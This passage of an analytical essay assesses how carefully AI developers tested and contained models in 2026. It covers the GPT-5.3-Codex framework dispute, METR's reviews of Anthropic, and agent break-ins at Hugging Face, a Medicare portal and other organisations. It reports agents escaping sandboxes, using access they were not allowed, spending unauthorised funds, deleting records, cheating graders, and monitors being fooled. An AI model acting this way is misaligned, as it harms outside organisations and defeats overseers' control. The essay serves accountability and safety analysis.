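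More testing time would not necessarily have changed the outcome, because the testers had already noticed the problem but lacked a measurement of it and the authority to stop the launch without one. OpenAI also had some warning. Its GPT-4o system card, published in August 2024, almost three months after the model's launch, noted that some early users spoke as if they were forming a bond with the model. By April 2025 the company had people researching emotional reliance but had not made it part of its launch tests, which looks like under-investment. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would let problems of this kind block a launch even when test results looked good.

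The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege in a wrongful-death suit that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o ahead of Google in May 2024. Other suits filed in November 2025 repeat the allegation. OpenAI has denied that it caused Raine's death. The claim about timing has some independent support. In July 2024, before any of these suits, the Washington Post reported that employees described testing compressed into a single week. OpenAI told the newspaper that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it had not cut corners. This evidence doesn't establish whether longer testing would have prevented any death. The flattering update to GPT-4o cannot have contributed to Raine's death, because he died two weeks before OpenAI released it.

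### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman announced it as the company's first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), however, states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out, so it applied the rating as a precaution. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests and completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

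OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a list of safeguards when a model is rated High. A table describes each risk in one column and the required safeguards in the next. For cybersecurity, the safeguards must protect against theft and misuse by the public. "For large-scale internal deployment", they must also protect against misalignment, where a model works against its developers' intentions. The safeguards column lists no further condition, but the risk column describes models that could get round OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

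OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of its Codex models for five months, but only by reviewing activity afterwards. It acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy the formal safeguards report described in its framework. It then added a note that it had recently realised the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had meant to require the internal safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it did not think this model had.

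The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore possibly California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, quoted OpenAI as "confident in our compliance". The company said that tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had confirmed that its model lacked long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

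The critics' reading is more natural. The requirements column limits the misuse safeguards to external deployment, but it includes no condition about autonomy. OpenAI's reading is still possible, because a safeguard should address a risk and the risk column mentions autonomy.

OpenAI's weak evidence is a bigger problem than the wording of its rule. The company admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Outside testers got mixed results. Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of its multi-stage attack scenarios, while US government testers saw it still making progress on hard tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI treated uncertainty about hacking ability as a reason for caution, but uncertainty about autonomy as a reason to require less. It also clarified the rule in the document that accompanied the release, when it could have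 amended the framework beforehand with a single sentence. Competitive pressure may explain the hurry, since OpenAI was trying to regain its lead in coding, but it hardly explains why nobody had fixed the sentence earlier.

The argument resumed in July 2026 after OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, and the Midas Project's founder asked where the safeguards were now, according to Nolan. In August OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had not covered every training and test run in which models could use tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, at least for its most capable models. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This is much closer to what the critics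 thought the February rating required.

### Why public release is the wrong checkpoint for some risks

A check before public release makes sense for misuse by outsiders, who don't have access to the model until then, but it comes too late for other dangers. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist. A model with access to a company's code could sabotage research on its first day of internal use, or attack outside systems while staff are still testing it. If a model speeds up AI research, the effect begins inside the company and may be large even if the company never sells the model.

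Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, warned about this gap at a Washington briefing on 29 September 2026. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Chan as saying that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that often "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this was potentially a factor in some of the year's security incidents but did not name any. OpenAI had already acknowledged that it intentionally left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic had also acknowledged that its models were running without the monitoring and classifiers it uses for the public when they hacked three companies.

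Testers who want to know whether a model can write a dangerous program have to turn off its refusals. They have much less excuse for failing to monitor the model and cut it off from the internet, since these safeguards would not interfere with most such tests.

Checking a model before internal use would also be better evidence of a company's priorities than checking it before release, because the company's own engineers would have to wait for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models and includes a section on how the company reviews a model before deploying it internally. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, tested one of Anthropic's internal safeguards by sending a researcher to work inside the company for several weeks and play the part of a misbehaving AI. METR (2026) said in its June progress report that the researcher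 disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost at once, so METR thought current models would find such an attack very hard.

### Longer documents and more outside testers

Companies now publish much more about their tests than they did in 2023, including unfavorable results. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex lists four outside testers: Irregular, Apollo Research, and government institutes in the United States and Britain. The British institute found a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards on many subjects, in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, the jailbreak worked on 78% of a set of requests that the safeguards should have blocked. Testers in OpenAI's own exercise found six complete universal jailbreaks in 1,375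 hours.

OpenAI decided not to delay the release over the jailbreaks found in its own exercise, because it could also detect and ban abusive accounts. That is defensible, since no developer knows how to prevent every jailbreak. But it means the testers' findings were considered in a decision that the testers had no say in.

METR's work shows how outside testing has deepened. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" that, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), made the evaluators more confident that their results were not misleading. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI, took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. The study became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

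Anthropic has also let METR review its published risk reports since October 2025. The August 2026 report was 186 pages long. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been sceptical of these reports but now thought he had been wrong, because Anthropic was disclosing alarming things it could have kept private.

Reviewers have sometimes found fault with what they were given. Anthropic's February report concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests.

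### What METR found in the August risk report

Anthropic wrote in the public text of its August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was more tentative. Anthropic's best estimate there was slightly under two, and it thought the true figure was probably lower still, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

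Anthropic's public sentence was accurate if the company's estimate was right. But readers of the public version could not tell how close the company thought it was to doubling the pace of progress, the threshold at which its safety policy considers a model "highly capable".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), writing that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed.

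The review was part of a larger investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and holding some fifteen interviews, without payment. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Benchmark scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave 1.1 to 2.9.

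Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to say where redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

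Anthropic's reason is credible, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would accelerate the race. But the redactions also protect its commercial lead, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the missing material served each purpose, though a government reviewer with the full text could. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a tradeoff for getting the assessment, but wanted Congress to demand the complete version.

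Letting an outsider publish such findings is modest evidence of good faith, because Anthropic risked embarrassment over its August wording. A company that wanted only praise would not have given METR so much access. But Dario Amodei was already arguing in September that the industry should slow down because AI was helping to build its successors. A finding that research had sped up supported his case, so Anthropic could allow it more easily than a finding that its safeguards had failed.

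### What a fair measure of testing would count

Automation can make testing both shorter and better. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 runs. The chance of seeing this at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ,

which is about 95% for 30,000 runs. People who managed 50 runs a day each would need 600 working days between them, but an automated system might finish overnight. A company that cut this test from a month to a day would have lost nothing.

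The formula assumes that the test detects the danger when it appears. OpenAI's automated tests would not have flagged GPT-4o's flattery however long they ran, because none of them measured it. Giving people time to explore a model is still the best way to find problems that nobody has thought to test for, such as the capabilities that emerged two months into the work on GPT-4. A fair record of testing would therefore list the automated runs and the hours of open-ended human work separately.

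It would also say what the testers could examine and who controlled what they wrote. METR's recent work for Anthropic varied a good deal in both respects. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered another part of the August report and was much lighter than the November review.

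| METR's work | Time | Access | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1, September | 10 working days with the model | The model and its visible reasoning, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview | Could review and edit, with METR approving the final text |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | Not stated | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact, but redacted nothing |
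| Investigation of faster research, November | 11 weeks | The private risk report, extensive internal data, about 15 interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

The longest of these investigations had the richest data but also the most redactions, and the one with hands-on access to a model lasted two weeks. Neither length nor independence alone captures most of what made each one useful.

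Testers also need someone who will act on what they find. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice. METR can correct the record by publishing its disagreement with Anthropic, but its November review appeared 113 days after the date Anthropic's report covered, too late to delay the models it described. If Anthropic was by then improving its models at twice the old rate, those 113 days were equivalent to more than seven months of progress at the earlier pace.

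## What the security breaches by AI agents in 2026 revealed

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems while the companies were training or testing the agents. The break-ins are useful evidence of complacency because the companies did not produce them deliberately, unlike policies or system cards. But how much blame each company deserves depends on what it knew beforehand, which precautions it had left out and how quickly it acted.

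| Developer | What its agents did | Company found out | Told those affected | Public learned | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 21 July | Stronger isolation; monitoring of more training and tests |
| OpenAI | Entered an Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September | 23 September, from the prime minister | No live internet in training or tests |
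| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations' systems, from April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | Live blocking of escape attempts; rules for test partners |
| Anthropic | Broke into outside systems, January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | A much wider search of past records |
| Meta | Entered another company's systems during a test | | | August | |
| Google | Entered three companies' systems during tests | | | September | |

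CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Both companies confirmed the incidents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated computers that should have kept them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and agents that were stuck rarely gave up. They got out of the sandbox, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and searched for the answers on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The 198 unsolved tasks accounted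 for 93% of the tasks they discussed. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories, although most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grading program would have accepted.

OpenAI had plenty of warning that its agents would try something like this, though it could hardly have foreseen the exact route, because they exploited flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent trying to reach the internet on 8 May because its task was impossible without it. Other agents succeeded on 26 May, and around then an internal team noticed the forbidden access and the message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same hacking test that later caused the breach, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control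 of an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

Impossible tasks, the message board and escapes through the same internal service had all appeared by the end of May, so it is hard to accept OpenAI's description of the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Diane Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy is a better explanation, since the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board that their colleagues had seen six weeks earlier.

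OpenAI also had a suitable precaution that it did not use in these tests. Its monitors check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and they already covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. But even a cruder monitor would have had plenty of evidence to detect. One agent that declined to join in described the others' activity as "clearly infrastructure hacking".

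Hugging Face detected the attack first. It announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. It traced the activity to its agents, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. OpenAI had taken weeks to understand what its agents were doing, but it disclosed the breach within two days of the alarm.

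OpenAI's failure to monitor these tests looks like under-investment, because it had built a monitoring tool and used it elsewhere. Competitive pressure might explain why OpenAI resumed hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over part of its infrastructure, but the company has not said why it resumed so soon.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian breach did much less damage, but OpenAI handled it worse. Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, has a portal that publishes statistics on health spending and drug subsidies. When the portal denied an OpenAI agent access to some information, the agent found an unauthorised way in. It opened public and non-public files but no individual's medical data. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively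 minor".

OpenAI found the breach in mid-August while reviewing old training and test records after the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September, in an email to a public inbox. That was 84 days after the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the breach, then went nearly four more without telling the people who ran the portal. An Associated Press story dated the breach to 18 July, but other reports put it in June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

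OpenAI replied that it had wanted to complete its investigation before sending a full account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The Australian agency was also slow to act. It read the email on 11 September, told the country's cyber-intelligence service on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

The general danger was foreseeable by June, because an OpenAI team had seen agents get forbidden internet access about three weeks earlier. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing. It could have done so before the breach, though that would have made some training tasks harder to run.

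OpenAI took four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and that silence is more revealing than the breach itself. Competitive pressure does not excuse it, because sending an email would not have delayed any product. OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of its own alarm, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to the police, whereas Australia knew nothing. A more innocent explanation for the difference is that the Hugging Face attack was recent, while the Medicare breach was an old episode among many that OpenAI was sorting through. But the agent had found a weakness that anyone else could have used, and the government could not repair it until OpenAI reported it.

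### Anthropic's open internet connection

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and found three break-ins, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the exercises, had left the connection open.

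Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case: an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

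This failure was easier to foresee than OpenAI's, because the models did not need to discover a flaw in the sandbox and misconfigured connections are among the most common faults in computing. The missing precautions were also ordinary. Anthropic wrote that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense" and had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards.

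Checking a connection takes very little time compared with the 10 to 34 hours each of these runs lasted, so under-investment is a better explanation than competitive pressure. But Anthropic also admitted that by spring 2026 it was creating training tasks "faster than our systems could vet them", which does suggest haste. When it stopped to check, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as rewarding models that cheated. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the break-ins, though it has not found a definite cause.

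Anthropic moved quickly once it began its review on 23 July. It stopped all hacking tests that day, found the three cases the next day and started telling the affected organisations on 27 July. The public learned of the cases on 30 July. But nobody had noticed the earliest of the three for about three months, or the January case for about seven. The first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed the January case, which staff came across while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

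Anthropic at first understated its models' responsibility for the incidents. In July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test setup was mostly to blame. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away strong evidence that their targets were real. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. Anthropic also disclosed in September that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which the company had not mentioned in July.

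Anthropic said it based its first conclusions on limited analysis because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That was a reasonable trade-off, and its correction six weeks later, against its own interest, is some evidence of good faith. OpenAI's first account did not last either. On 28 July the company said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). Outsiders should treat a company's first explanation of an incident as provisional, especially when it is reassuring.

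### New containment and monitoring

Anthropic has built a classifier that monitors tests as they run, blocks escape attempts before they take effect and alerts a person. Partners who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now check before every test that the sandbox is sealed, and should confirm that the task is possible. They must also phrase restrictions as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a model told it has no internet access may treat any website it reaches as fake.

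OpenAI has isolated its test machines more strongly from the internet and set clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. An outside review that METR published in October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), found gaps in the company's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI then widened its coverage. Both companies also paused some training.

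These measures address the causes the companies identified, and several slow research down, but they are incomplete. One set of Anthropic's new monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident, although the live blocking system reliably catches that kind of behaviour. In a simulated version of the same exercise, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

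### Nineteen cases, a hundred warnings, tens of thousands of episodes

In September, OpenAI published the first six incidents under a new disclosure framework, as Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. By mid-October its list had 19. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one incident that OpenAI rated critical, an agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned".

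Other figures are much larger because they count different things. OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. OpenAI also said that the UK's AI Security Institute had identified a separate, unrelated set of 19 events in its own hacking test, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest involving another developer's models. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access in that test.

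Someone who thinks OpenAI was careless can point out that outside researchers, not OpenAI, revealed that its agents had used a German wiki as a message board (Fortune, 2026). They can also point to how long the behaviour went on. Others later traced the agents to 12 more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, where they had made close to 30 edits between May and July (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI may even have trained its models to misbehave. In the hospital-bed case, the automated grader did not consistently flag what the agent had done. Yoshua Bengio argues that when a grader misses cheating, "it pays out anyway", which makes cheating more likely next time. OpenAI's own analysis found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that helped produce the main model in the Hugging Face attack, and that training then reinforced it.

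There is also a strong case for a kinder reading. An incident like the one at Hugging Face requires models that can find unknown flaws in software, so a company with weaker models would never have one, however careless it was. OpenAI was not obliged to publish most of this. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, one of the company's most persistent critics, told Fortune that America's transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events". OpenAI's list of incidents would also have been much shorter if it had never searched its old records. Most of its cases happened before the reforms of July and August, so the disclosures in the autumn mainly reflect more searching, not worsening behaviour.

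The number of published incidents, N, can be written as

N = U × r × f × p,

where U is how much the agents are used, r is the number of incidents per hour of use, f is the share of incidents that anyone finds, and p is the share of those that the company publishes. Suppose that within a year use triples, the rate of incidents halves, and the share found rises from 10% to 40%, while the company goes on publishing everything. The count rises sixfold (3 × 0.5 × 4), although the agents behave twice as well. These numbers are invented, but they show why a raw count is almost useless as a measure of care. A company could also cut its count to zero by not looking.

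### What would separate carelessness from openness

The rate of incidents per unit of use would be a much better measure than a count, because it would show whether agents are becoming safer as companies use them more. Anthropic came close to publishing such a rate. Its first search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, involved a break-in. If some of those runs had no open connection, the rate among the rest must be higher. Gray Swan's cheating figures are also rates, but they come from set tests, not from ordinary work inside a company. A rising rate would be hard for a company to excuse, but a falling one would not prove that it had become more careful, since the models might simply have improved.

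The share of incidents that a company finds itself is a better measure of its monitoring. Anthropic found all four of the cases in its own tests, and the two organisations it reached first had noticed nothing. OpenAI also found the Medicare breach itself, but Hugging Face and the wiki researchers found other incidents before it did. The share is hard to measure because nobody can count the incidents that everyone missed, but independent searches would help. If outside researchers found ten incidents and the company had already logged five of them, its own searches would probably be catching about half of all incidents, provided that both kinds of search tend to find the same sorts of incident.

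A company can be slow to notice an incident or slow to tell the victim afterward. OpenAI took about eight days to notice the Hugging Face incident and one more day to tell the victim. In the Medicare case, it took about eight weeks to notice and nearly four more weeks to tell the victim. Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest of its first three cases and then three days to start telling people. The time to notice depends partly on how well the agents' activity blends in with legitimate work, but a company has almost complete control over how soon it then tells the victim. That second delay is therefore the best evidence of the company's attitude, and its length in the Medicare case counts heavily against OpenAI.

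Repeated failures are perhaps the clearest sign of carelessness, because a company can claim to be surprised only the first time. OpenAI's agents escaped through the same internal service in May and again in July, after staff had noticed the first escape and only days after other staff had repaired the service. That is worse than Anthropic's repeated failure, in which one partner's faulty setup caused all four incidents, because nobody at the time had noticed the earlier ones. The August reforms provide a clear date from which to judge both companies. As of mid-October, the latest case on OpenAI's list, from 6 October, was of a different kind, in which an automated grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. If agents keep escaping through unchecked connections or unmonitored tests in 2027, being open about it will do little to defend the companies against the charge of carelessness.

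So far, outsiders have mostly had to rely on what the companies agreed to show them. At OpenAI's invitation, METR and Redwood Research examined how the models behaved in the Hugging Face attack. METR has also agreed with Anthropic to investigate the company's four incidents, with access to staff and confidential records. Governments can demand more, and an Australian inquiry is considering whether OpenAI broke the law and could face criminal charges.

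By mid-October, the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the kind of testing during which all the break-ins in the table took place.

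## Delays, withheld models and other decisions that cost money

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models or stopped training during 2026. Some of these decisions probably cost them a lot of money, which may make the decisions better evidence of the companies' priorities than a policy or a signature. But even a careless company stops work when hackers break into its computers, when it is short of chips or when its lawyers are nervous, so outsiders have to ask what else a company gained from each delay.

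### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave the model only to selected organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, which let them use it to secure their own software. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the public version had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

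Anthropic probably lost about two months of general sales of its strongest model. Outsiders could see that the model was not on general sale, but not how much money Anthropic lost. They could also check part of the reason for withholding it. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that the model was much better in practice at finding flaws. So the danger was real, though Anthropic may have played it up.

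The restriction also has commercial explanations. A company without enough chips to serve a large model to everyone loses little by serving it to a few. Anthropic could also have faced lawsuits if criminals had used the model, and the restriction was good publicity. The safeguards on Fable 5 are harder to explain this way, because a customer with a legitimate security question may get a worse answer from the weaker model. Anthropic made its product less useful to make it safer, a tradeoff an unconcerned company would avoid. Still, a developer whose model is seven months ahead of the trend can delay a release more easily than one struggling to keep up.

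### OpenAI's two pauses

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model learns by trial and error. The company also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could restart. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of its work with Astra were still on hold.

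Smaller training runs and tests continued during OpenAI's pause, and safety and alignment work was due to move first to the new, more secure systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the pause "narrower than the word implies". OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure, and outsiders have little evidence beyond its own account.

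Even a careless company would have done much of this. OpenAI disclosed that by 19 July its agents had full administrator access to one of its research clusters, so carrying on as before would have endangered its own research as well as everyone else's systems. The hold on the largest run is a better sign of care, because OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead, which goes beyond repairing the damage.

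Yet OpenAI says it began training a model much more powerful than Astra on 28 August, ten days after announcing that hold. The two statements are compatible if the new model was starting with pretraining, in which a model learns from data and does not act on other computers. OpenAI could then delay the stage that had produced the summer's trouble without delaying the next increase in scale. The hold was a real precaution against more escapes, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI had decided to build more powerful models more slowly.

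OpenAI paused training for a second time in September after an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send queries to a public chatbot, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, wrote that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped." The company said it would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and trying again to break its own defences.

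In early July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over part of its infrastructure. In September, it stopped running its best models because of an escape that seems to have done far less harm, a marked change in conduct within three months. But Sam Altman addressed the UN Security Council and Australia's prime minister rebuked the company that same week, so a quick restart would have looked terrible. OpenAI alone also decided whether it had met its condition for resuming.

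### Anthropic's pause in the summer

Anthropic disclosed around the start of September that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents that became public in late July. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compared this with OpenAI's pause and noted that both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars. To Nolan, they seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers would leave.

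The pause ended before most people heard of it, so outsiders could not observe it. Some of Anthropic's other measures look less like a hurried response to bad publicity. It began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, three months before the incidents became public. It also blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. But these measures protect Anthropic's trade secrets as well as the public, so a company that cared only about its secrets might have taken them too.

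Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, thought the companies should slow down "proactively" next time, before anyone lost control of a model.

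### Amodei's argument for slowing down

Dario Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down in his September essay. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little economic damage, but he thought that within six to twelve months, a group of agents that was just as badly behaved and much more capable might take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had been its own.

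He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He believed that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now learn a lot about misbehaviour from existing models.

His plan had three steps. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of continuous access an employee has. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving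 evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else, and by November it had begun working with some.

Letting in outside evaluators costs little money and may not delay anything, but it is a fairly good signal in Spence's sense, because a careless company has far more to fear than a careful one from outsiders who can read its internal messages. The signal is weaker if the company controls what the evaluators publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's investigation of how fast its research was moving.

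### What Anthropic did in November

The September essay committed Anthropic to being monitored but not to slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced several measures that did slow the company down.

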